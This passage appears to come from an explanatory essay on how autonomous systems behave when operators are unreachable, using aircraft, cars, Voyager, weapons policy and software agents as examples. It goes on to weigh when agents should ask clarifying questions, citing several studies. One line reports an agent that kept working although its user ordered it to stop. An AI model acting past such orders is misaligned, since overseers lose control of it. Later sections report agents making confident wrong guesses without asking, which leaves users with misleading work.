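An aircraft's first priority after losing contact is to be predictable. Controllers can't give it instructions, so they have to steer everyone else around it. The procedures therefore resemble what piloted aircraft already do when their radios fail. An aircraft that chose a cleverer route might be more dangerous, because nobody else would know where it was going. Under US guidance from 2023, an arriving aircraft flies to the last point that controllers cleared it to, joins the published approach and lands.

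Carrying on is reasonable here because the flight plan is detailed, the destination rarely changes within an hour, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Operators also prepare for the plan to fail. CFI Notebook, a reference site for flight instructors, recommends choosing in advance where the aircraft can end its flight if nobody can recover it. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's planned rule for drones that routinely fly beyond their pilots' sight was still under federal review on 3 December.

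### Cars that stop by themselves

A car can stop, so its designers usually program it to enter a safe state. SAE International, the engineering body that defined the industry's levels of driving automation, calls this state the minimal risk condition. The car is stable and stopped, which reduces the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip.

At SAE's level 3, the car first prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, if the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds after the prompt before slowing to a stop. The car thus has two fallbacks, first a handover and then a safe state. At level 4, the car must reach the minimal risk condition without relying on a driver.

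Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and how many other cars stop too. One car waiting at a junction where the traffic lights have failed is a nuisance, but during the San Francisco blackout many Waymo cars waited at once and added to the congestion.

Getting to the safe state can also do harm. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. It stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because it had misjudged the collision and did not register that she was underneath it. A fallback that requires further action relies on the agent's understanding of its surroundings, which may already be wrong.

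### Voyager's six-week timer

NASA's two Voyager probes left Earth in 1977, and since November 2026 a radio signal has taken a day to reach Voyager 1. Each probe has a command-loss timer, which resets when a command arrives from Earth. Matsumoto (2016), in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, reports that engineers had set the timer to six weeks. They tried to send a reset every week, but the antennas they needed were not always free.

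If the timer runs out, the probe acts as though it can no longer receive commands. It tries to restore contact by switching between the pieces of hardware that might be causing the problem. If that fails, a stored programme called the backup mission load continues the mission on a smaller scale. Engineers wrote the first version for Voyager 2, whose backup receiver had failed in 1978, and by 2016 neither probe had needed it.

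The timer works because operators are expected to reset it every week. If one reset in five failed to get through, and the failures were independent, six in a row would fail about once in 16,000 six-week periods. But the failures may not be independent. Only the Australian station can reach Voyager 2, and it needs its 70-metre antenna to send a command, so one long repair to that antenna could block all six resets.

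The storage agent has no such schedule. If the head of IT usually writes only when something is wrong, a week without messages means little. If she had promised a short message every morning, a missed one would be a reason to be careful, and the agent could try calling her before doing anything else.

Voyager's engineers also had to change how the probes responded to some computer errors. The original software put a probe into a quiet state until people on Earth intervened. According to Matsumoto, this was ideal during the planetary encounters but became impractical as signals took longer, antenna time grew scarce and the team shrank from about 50 people to 12. In 1995 engineers wrote a patch that restarts some critical functions automatically. They activated it about ten years later, and it worked as designed when one of Voyager 1's processors failed in 2014. They also lengthened another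 timer, which makes a probe turn towards the sun, from 2 days to 30 because 2 days no longer gave them enough time to respond.

The backup programme can itself become outdated. The probes lose about 4 watts of power a year, so in 2016 the engineers were preparing a schedule for the programme to switch off instruments. In effect, they were recording what they would want after losing contact, and they could revise the schedule as long as the probes could receive commands.

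Voyager 1's signal disappeared for two scheduled sessions on 18 and 19 October 2026. It came back on 20 October, before engineers had sent any corrective commands. They found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026)). In mid-November the probe stopped sending data, although it was still broadcasting a plain radio signal at the end of the month (Foust, *Light-day journey* (2026)). A command-loss timer doesn't detect a failure in outgoing communication, because it tracks only whether commands arrive. Likewise, the storage agent may receive every message from the head of IT while its own reports go to a mailbox she never opens.

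### Weapons and jammed links

US policy on uncrewed weapons that lose contact with their operators is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The original text requires designers to make sure that, if communications degrade or fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform does not "autonomously select and engage" any target or group of targets that an authorised human operator has not already chosen.

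Under this rule, a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets a person has chosen, may still attack those targets after losing contact. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that the directive does not require a person in the loop for every weapon. It also covers autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves once somebody has activated them. The rule prevents a semi-autonomous weapon from becoming an autonomous one when its radio breaks. A similar rule would suit the storage agent, which should never gain permission to delete a folder because the head of IT failed to reply.

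The department revised the directive in January 2023. The new version kept the definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped the word "human" before "operator", according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and the deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published revision.

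Vulnerability to jamming is a strong argument for giving weapons more autonomy. If a drone stops its mission when it loses its link, an enemy can defeat it with a radio transmitter. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, because the drones no longer needed a stable link. Some senior US defence leaders have also said that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

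Bondar's figures support automating navigation and the final approach, which the 2012 clause allows if a person has already picked the target. They don't show that the drone should pick a new target when it can't find the first. But allowing that may be a small further step. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A commander losing drones to jamming would have a reason to ask for a change of policy.

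Even when a person chose the target, the decision to attack it can go out of date. An operator may still want to destroy an enemy vehicle, but if an ambulance pulls up beside it after the link fails, she can't call off the attack. The age of her decision matters more if the target moves or civilians are nearby than if the target is a bunker in an empty field.

### Unanswered prompts in software agents

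A software agent can usually wait for an answer without much harm, and many products let the user decide in advance whether it should. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes several options in Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, so work stops if the user is away. In "dontAsk" mode, meant for automated scripts, the agent refuses any action that would have required a prompt and continues with what the user approved earlier. In auto mode, a classifier makes the decision instead of a person.

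None of these Claude Code modes automatically approves the tool the agent uses to ask the user a question. This exception is sensible because a classifier can't determine which of two report formats the user prefers.

Other products have made different choices. According to its documentation from early 2026, OpenClaw lets users choose what happens when a command needs approval but no approval screen is reachable. It can refuse all such commands, run only those on an approved list, or run them all. In 2025 the programming agent Devin showed users its plan and by default went ahead after a short wait, unless they had told it to wait for approval.

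Automatic continuation treats silence as consent, but silence is good evidence of consent only if the user was looking. Suppose she would object to one plan in ten, and always says so if she sees a plan she dislikes. If she sees 95% of plans in time, the chance that she would object to a plan she hasn't answered is 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%. If she sees only 30% in time, the chance is 0.07/0.97, or about 7%, not much lower than the 10% before the agent asked. A countdown therefore suits a user who has just started the job and is still at her desk much better than one who has left it to run overnight.

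Automatic refusal can also mislead the agent. If the agent records the refusal as the operator's decision, it may conclude that she wants to keep the folder, and it may never ask again. The log should show whether each approval or refusal came from the operator or from a timeout.

### Permission that runs out

The operator can also limit in advance how long silence counts as permission. Computer scientists use the word "lease" for a right that expires unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. During a lease, which lasts a short time, the server can't change a file without approval from the computer that holds the copy. If that computer crashes, the server can change the file once the lease ends.

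Suppose that at ten o'clock on Monday, the head of IT gives the storage agent a four-hour lease on the right to delete files. The lease expires at two o'clock, so when finance tells her on Tuesday morning about the audit, the agent has already stopped and the 2019 invoices are still there. The lease ends without any order, so she doesn't have to reach the agent, find the right words or rely on its memory. Summer Yue relied on orders to stop her agent, and they failed.

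A time limit on an agent's permission works only if software outside the model enforces it, for instance by having the storage system reject deletions after two o'clock. The agent also should not start a step that it can't finish in time, because losing permission to write files halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable.

The drawback is that the agent must stop whenever a lease expires before she renews it. If the clean-up takes 32 working hours, four-hour leases require seven renewals after the first grant. At two minutes each, these take only 14 minutes of her time, but the agent has to wait if she is in a meeting when a lease expires, and it loses the whole day if she is away on Tuesday. Eight-hour leases would need only three renewals, but the agent could then work for up to eight hours on outdated wishes instead of four.

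Renewing can become a habit too. If she clicks "renew" on Tuesday without thinking about the audit, the agent may again delete the invoices. She would be more likely to remember the audit if the prompt named the folders the agent would delete next. She could also set a short lease for permanent deletion and a much longer one for listing files or moving them to another disk, so that most of the work continues while she is away.

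### Undoing and waiting

The right fallback depends mainly on whether the agent can undo the action and whether waiting does harm.

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can undo the action** | Carry on, and keep the means of undoing it until she has looked | Carry on |
| **The agent cannot undo the action** | Hold | Find a reversible substitute, ask a deputy, or compare the likely losses |

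Suppose there is a 10% chance that the head of IT now wants to keep the folder, and she won't be reachable for ten hours. If she does want it, permanently deleting it would lose the company 600 minutes of staff time, so the expected loss from deleting it is 60 minutes. Moving it to another disk would take only 20 minutes to reverse, so the expected loss is 2 minutes.

If the drive has room to spare, waiting wastes 2 minutes an hour, or 20 in total. An agent that always continues would delete the folder and do worse than one that waited. But if the drive is about to fill up and prevent people from saving their work, waiting might waste 30 minutes an hour, or 300 in total. An agent that always stops would then do much worse than one that deleted the folder. In either case, moving the folder is better than waiting or deleting it, provided that the other disk has space.

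The 10% chance that her last instruction is out of date also grows as the instruction ages. If she changes her mind once every 40 working hours on average, and any change would mean keeping the folder, the chance is 1 − e^(−t/40) after t hours. That is about 10% after 4 hours and 39% after 20. After 28 hours it passes 50%, and the expected loss from deleting the folder passes 300 minutes, so the agent should wait even though the drive is about to fill up.

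The hardest cases involve urgent actions that nobody can undo. The dispute over jammed weapons is about one of these, since an attack is irreversible but a target that isn't attacked may go on to kill people. The head of IT can avoid most such cases if, before her flight, she reserves space on another disk, names a deputy who knows about the audit, and tells the agent which folders it must leave alone even if the drive fills up.

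## When should an agent ask instead of acting?

On most days the head of IT is reachable and could answer the storage agent within an hour or two. In the off-switch game, an agent that is unsure of her wishes gains by consulting her, but the game doesn't include the time she spends answering. In practice, the agent needs a rule for deciding when a question is worth her time.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

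Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out a rule in 1999 for when an agent should act and when it should ask. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as its user opened it. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that the user wanted to check the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut could then do this for the user, ask first, or do nothing.

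Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if she doesn't. Its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p. The values below use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1 but are invented to show how the rule works.

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if p is below 0.33, ask if p is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act if p is above 0.78. Asking is neither the best nor the worst option in either column, so it is the right choice when the program is unsure.

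The thresholds depend on what the user is doing. Unwanted help bothers her more when she is deep in other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, she loses more when help doesn't come, so the program can act when it is less sure. Questions also bother a busy person. If that lowers both values in the "Ask" row by 0.2, asking is never better than both of the other options, and it ties with them only when p is 0.56.

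Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offer until the reader had probably finished. If the reader didn't respond to the offer, LookOut apologised and withdrew.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected value of the best action after hearing an answer, minus the expected value of the best action without it. Suppose the storage agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to "old" meaning "not opened for two years" and 0.2 to it meaning "created more than two years ago". Deleting the right files is worth 10 minutes of the operator's time, and permanently deleting the wrong ones loses her 30 minutes.

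Acting on the likelier reading has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the operator answers correctly, the agent gets 10, which is 8 more, so it should ask if asking loses less than 8. If the agent moves files to a holding folder instead, a mistake loses only 2. Acting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, so the agent should ask only if asking loses less than 2.4.

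If the likelier reading has probability p, the right action gains G and the wrong one loses L, the answer is worth

(1 − p)(G + L),

as long as acting on the likelier reading is better than doing nothing. When it isn't, the agent would hold off without an answer, and the answer is worth the whole of G.

| Chance of the likelier reading | Answer's value if a mistake costs 30 | Answer's value if a mistake costs 2 |
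|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Under the formula, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of a question divided by G + L. If that cost is 2, the agent should ask before a permanent deletion when the chance is above 5%, but before moving files only when it is above about 17%.

An answer also becomes more valuable as the operator's last instruction ages. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of its reading of her instruction on Monday morning. Suppose also that she changes her mind at the earlier rate of once every 40 working hours, and that each change makes this reading wrong. By Tuesday morning, eight working hours later, the agent should be only about 78% sure, and the value of an answer about permanent deletion has risen from 2 to 8.9. That increase makes the question worth asking when it wasn't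 on Monday, even though nothing on the drive has changed.

### What a question costs

The operator needs time to read and answer a question, then more time to get back to what she was doing. The agent may also have to wait. Suppose answering takes 1 minute, recovering her concentration takes 3, and each hour the agent waits is as bad as losing 1.5 minutes of her time. With a two-hour wait, asking is equivalent to losing 7 minutes of her time. That is barely worthwhile before a permanent deletion and far too much before a move to the holding folder. If the agent can work on other folders in the meantime, the wait does no harm and the total falls to 4 minutes.

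As in the off-switch game, asking is worth less if the operator makes mistakes. If she picks the wrong reading with probability e, and the agent does what she says, the most it should give up for an answer falls from 8 to 8 − 40e. That limit is 4 if one answer in ten is wrong, and zero if one in five is wrong, because her answer is then no more reliable than the agent's guess.

An agent should confirm an unexpected answer before acting on it. Suppose the operator's answers are wrong one time in ten, and she chooses the reading the agent thought less likely. Given the agent's earlier estimate, there is a 69% chance that she means it, and permanently deleting files on that basis is worth −2.3 on average. The agent should first ask, "So I should delete files created before 2024, even if somebody opened them last week?" If she says yes, and her mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 95%.

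### Which question to ask

An agent may have several questions and time for only one. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the value of information to this choice. In their example, a person asks an online forum for help with the Ubuntu operating system but leaves out some details. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply. The make of the wifi card probably doesn't matter, and asking about one exact version on one type of processor would probably get a "no", which rules out very little.

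They score a question q about a post p as

Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a),

summed over the possible answers a. P is the probability of getting that answer, and U is how useful the post would be with the answer added. They don't subtract the value of the post as it stands, since that is the same for every question and wouldn't change the ranking.

Rao and Daumé trained a neural network to estimate both quantities from about 77,000 posts on three technical forums, each with a question somebody had asked and the poster's answer. For a new post, the system ranked ten candidate questions from similar posts. On 27.7% of 500 posts, its first choice was a question that at least one of two experts had called the best. A comparable network without the formula achieved this on 25.2% of posts, and random choice on 17.5%.

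That is a small gain, and the differences between the networks were no longer significant once the researchers removed the originally asked question from the candidates. The experts rarely agreed on the best question, but they agreed much more about which ones were reasonable. An agent probably loses little by asking its second-best question if the answer could change what it does.

The formula can rank only questions whose possible answers the agent has imagined. An open question such as "Is there anything here I should leave alone?" might prompt the operator to mention the audit, but the agent has no good way to estimate that question's value.

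### How a robot can tell that it is unsure

All of these calculations need a probability for each reading. A language model does assign probabilities to the words it might write next, but a long sentence gets a lower probability than a short one, and the model can express one plan in many ways. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoid both problems by turning the decision into a multiple-choice question. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows when somebody tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter:

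1. A language model proposes four different next steps, labelled A to D, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave". The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses between the letters, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. KnowNo discards every option that scores below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks the person to choose.

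The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into sets that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. Suppose they want the robot to be right 85% of the time. They rank the model's 400 scores for the correct options from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the threshold. If that score is 0.2, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2.

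This works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With the new one included there are 401 places, and in only 60 of them would the correct option score below the threshold. The robot therefore discards the right option at most about 15% of the time. (Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more cautiously, so that the limit holds with 99% probability for the particular examples they drew.)

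The argument holds even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the model scores the options poorly, fewer options are ruled out and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which had an odd preference for options D and E, KnowNo still chose the right plan at the target rate, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

In the kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot with the usual model chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time and completed 76% of the tasks, compared with 51% without help. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their combined probability, as estimated by the model, passed a set threshold, had to ask for help in 81% of cases to plan equally well. In a second test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences. It met its target of 75% but asked for help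 at least once in 92% of the trials.

### What KnowNo's guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average across situations like those in the examples, so a robot that is right 85% of the time could still be wrong every time on some rare kind of request. The guarantee also assumes the robot has correctly identified the objects around it, can carry out the step it chooses, and gets honest and accurate help.

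It also treats all mistakes alike, so putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a dish. A robot using value of information would ask much more readily about the bowl. A designer could partly correct for this by calibrating separately for dangerous actions, with a stricter target.

The guarantee no longer holds when the operator changes, because the threshold depends on what the first operator usually meant. Suppose the head of IT labels 400 requests, and by "old" she nearly always means "not opened for two years". Her successor uses "old" to mean "created long ago". The model gives his meaning a score of 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so it is discarded and only the wrong reading is left. The agent then acts without asking, as it would if it had understood him.

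A new task or a change in what the first operator wants can do the same. If her 400 examples date from before the audit, every one about old invoices has "delete the invoices" as the right answer. Fresh examples would restore the guarantee for a while. Labelling 400 took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks, so an operator would not want to do it every time her priorities changed.

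### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

KnowNo needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't show their customers. A developer can instead have the model write down how confident it is, but a single number doesn't show why the model is unsure. A shopping agent might report low confidence because forty shirts match the description or because the user never said which colour she wanted. It should look harder in the first case and ask her in the second.

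*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent rate how incomplete the request is separately from how confident it is in its action. Before each action, the agent first rates the request's incompleteness from 0 (only one possible interpretation) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). If the rating is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask.

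Matsnev tested this with five models in a simulated web shop and a simulated household, using about 100 tasks for each combination. He made half of the requests unclear by removing details such as a colour, or by asking for a mug to go "somewhere". The F1 score he used is high only if an agent asks about most of the unclear requests and few of the clear ones. The average score across the models was 0.46 in the shop and 0.68 in the household, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that reported one confidence figure.

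The averages combine very different results across models and tasks. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked about roughly 83% of the unclear requests. GPT-5.1 asked about only 11%, and most of its questions concerned requests that were already clear. In the household, GPT-5.1 asked about roughly 48% of the unclear requests, and 94% of its questions were warranted. A threshold for asking that works well for one model and task may therefore work poorly for another, and these agents had no calibration step to correct for this.

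Although the agents asked better questions, their average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% across all of Matsnev's tests, including some with only clear requests. He found that some agents spent their reasoning on whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to choosing an action. The models were also overconfident about their actions in every test, so a developer who used their confidence figures uncorrected in the formula for an answer's value would get an agent that asks too little.

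### Asking for the most information

Matsnev's method determines when an agent should ask but gives little help with what to say. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small separate model, the clarifier, to decide both. It monitors an agent handling simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. After each tool result, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

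Its training target approximates expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, measured as entropy. If two readings have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits, and a reliable answer removes all of it.

Nobody can calculate this over every goal a customer might have, so Deng and colleagues use practice tasks where they know the goal. They reward each question by how much its answer raises the probability the model assigns to that goal. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only adds clutter can earn less than zero. The simulated customer reveals information only when a question is specific and relevant. If it also answered vague questions, the clarifier would have been rewarded for asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

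The clarifier was trained on shop tasks and tested with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the agents' average success rate from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%. With an untrained clarifier several times larger, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the rate was 23.0%. Questions that look sensible can also fail to help. A version trained to write questions that another model judged good did as well on shop tasks, but on airline tasks it did worse than asking no questions.

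The gain is real but modest, and there is little room to increase it. One of the five agents completed 15.4% of its tasks without asking questions, 17.8% with the clarifier, and 18% when it had the customer's full wishes from the start, so most of its failures had nothing to do with missing information. When the researchers let the clarifier ask more freely, that agent's success rate rose to just over 21%, then stopped improving once the limit passed about 16 questions. The customer was simulated, and the head of IT would mind being asked that many.

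Information gain also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. Settling the meaning of "old" gains 0.72 bits whether the loss from a mistake is 30 or 2. Asking whether to label the archive folder in blue or green gains a full bit if the agent has no idea which she prefers. A clarifier trained this way is better suited to choosing between questions on the same subject than to deciding whether to interrupt her. Its training also assumes that the goal stays fixed for the whole conversation, which is reasonable for a customer returning a lamp but not for a four-day clean-up.

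### At the start, midway, or with a stated assumption

At the start of a job, the operator is still at her desk with the task fresh in her mind, and the agent has no work to redo. But it hasn't opened any files yet, so it must guess which questions will matter. Suppose a question takes up one minute at the start and seven minutes later on, when it interrupts her and holds up the work. Asking in advance then saves time on average only if the issue has more than a one-in-seven chance of coming up. The agent should ask what "old" means straight away, but it shouldn't ask about every kind of file that might be on the drive.

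An agent usually asks better-informed questions midway through a task. Deng's clarifier waits until the agent has tried something, and can then ask for the exact detail that was missing. The storage agent can ask about a folder called "2019 invoices" only after it has found one. Asking midway also reveals whether the operator has changed their mind since Monday morning.

The agent can also state its assumption and carry on: "I'm taking 'old' to mean not opened for two years. Tell me if that's wrong." If r is the probability that the operator reads this in time, the message has r times the value of an answer, and reading it takes her perhaps a minute. The table compares the options with acting in silence, using the earlier figures.

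| | Permanent deletion | Holding folder |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | +1 | −4.6 |
| Ask and work on other folders meanwhile | +4 | −1.6 |
| State the assumption, if she reads half of such notes in time | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| State the assumption, if she reads one in ten | +0.7 | +0.1 |

If an agent can undo its work, its best choice is to state its assumption and proceed, even if the operator seldom reads its notes. Before a permanent deletion, the agent should ask and work on something else while it waits for an answer. Stating the assumption and proceeding with the deletion is nearly as good, but only if the operator reads her messages.

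The agent can also do whatever is right under both readings. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends doing less in such cases, but doing it correctly. The storage agent could begin with files that are old in both senses and save its question for the others. It will then know how many others there are, and there may be too few to ask about.

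### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Considering which actions depend on assumptions resembles estimating the value of information, since a question is useless if every likely answer leads to the same action. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to judge the drawbacks of asking.

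Under the version OpenAI published in October 2026, models also use memories as evidence of what people intend. A model that remembers how a user defined "old" last month has less need to ask again, but she may have changed her preference since then. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, considers them similar in philosophy and in practice. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

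The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and otherwise not assume too much about what the user "really" wants. On long autonomous jobs, Claude should avoid waiting where it reasonably can, for instance by asking someone a question and continuing with other work, or by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. The constitution says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The figures for the storage agent are consistent with this.

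Company-wide guidance can't account for how much a particular operator minds being interrupted, or how serious a particular mistake would be for her. LookOut let its users set the values of the outcomes, or just choose the two probabilities at which it would start to ask and start to act. The head of IT could do something similar in a sentence, by telling the agent to ask before it permanently deletes anything, and otherwise to make its best guess and send her a list of its assumptions at four o'clock.

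## How well do today's agents ask, and can they be trained to ask better?

Under the rule for asking, an agent should ask more often when it is less sure what its operator wants. The best evidence on whether agents do this in real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people used Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it.

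People gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each action. Some of the difference may arise because people who never learn to trust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

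| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
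| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude might have prevented some of the interruptions in the first row by asking for the missing context, but asking at the start could not have prevented those in the last row, because people changed what they wanted after the work began.

Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. Researchers can judge whether a question was worth asking only on tasks where they know what information is missing.

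### What asking recovers

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from complete requests. They might remove the goal, a constraint such as a budget, the name of the file to use, or background such as which team should get a report. They then ran agents on each shortened request several times. If every run failed, the missing information was essential, and if every run succeeded, the agents could work it out.

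They kept 285 shortened requests and gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The user was played by a language model that knew the original request. It answered questions about the deleted parts and told the agent to use its best judgement about everything else. The table shows how often each model asked questions and how its success rate changed when it had the tool. A model succeeded at a task if at least one of three attempts worked.

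| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Success without and with asking | Coding tasks: runs with a question | Success without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

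Opus 4.5 solved all the tool-use tasks when it had the full requests. With incomplete requests it lost 53 points, and asking recovered 31 of them. Pu and colleagues chose half of the incomplete requests because agents always failed on them, so the size of the loss means little. The recovery is more informative, as is the difference between tool use and coding. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of tool-use runs but only 11% of coding runs. An operator who has seen an agent ask sensible questions in one job therefore can't assume that it will do so in the next.

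Asking helped much less in a third set of tasks, which simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of those runs but gained only 6.5 points. Even with complete requests, it succeeded on 61.5% of these tasks, so missing information was just one of its problems.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 asks fewer questions when the user seems less willing to be interrupted. When its instructions said that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions, and asking raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It kept about two-thirds of the gain with fewer than half the questions. On average, the questions it dropped had added about half as much to the score as the ones it still asked, which suggests that it was fairly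 good at choosing which to drop.

### Gaps that agents don't notice

Sonnet could weigh up those questions only because it had detected that something was missing. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues found that agents that search the web and write long reports often fail to detect this. They collected queries that three junior researchers had given such an agent and then rewritten after an unsatisfactory answer. The original queries most often lacked limits on scope, precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks.

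One question was about using an inhaled mist of tranexamic acid, a drug that slows bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the surgery, the agent wrote mainly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When all the removable details were missing, scores on that benchmark fell by 60% to 65%. The researchers checked citations on the other two benchmarks and found them about as accurate as before. A reader could therefore get a well-sourced report on the wrong question without noticing.

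The next table shows how the agents responded on the first benchmark when all those details were missing.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The study may overstate the problem slightly, since an agent could notice a gap without writing anything about it. The version of DR Tulu that the junior researchers used also couldn't take follow-up messages, so that agent had little reason to ask.

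An agent can be more likely to overlook missing information when a vague phrase stands in its place than when it is simply left out. Pu and colleagues found that when they replaced a file's name with "the file" instead of deleting it, agents often made a confident but wrong guess. Similarly, "old files" in the head of IT's instruction sounds like a complete description, so the storage agent may pick one meaning without noticing that there are others.

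### Noticing without asking

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models could often tell whether a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer such questions, they overwhelmingly answered directly instead of asking for clarification. Giving them relevant documents widened the gap, because they had more to base an answer on and asked even less. A storage agent that can read a whole drive is in a similar position, since it can nearly always find some evidence for a guess.

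The research agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, their answers lost more quality than those of agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps an agent notices tend to be more serious, in which case stating the assumption did no harm itself. Stating it could not have helped either, because nobody was there to object in these runs.

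### Questions that don't help

Agents that ask questions can still ask poor ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests for this with tasks from which people have removed three to five pieces of information. The agent can question a simulated helper, which supplies a missing piece only if the question asks directly about it.

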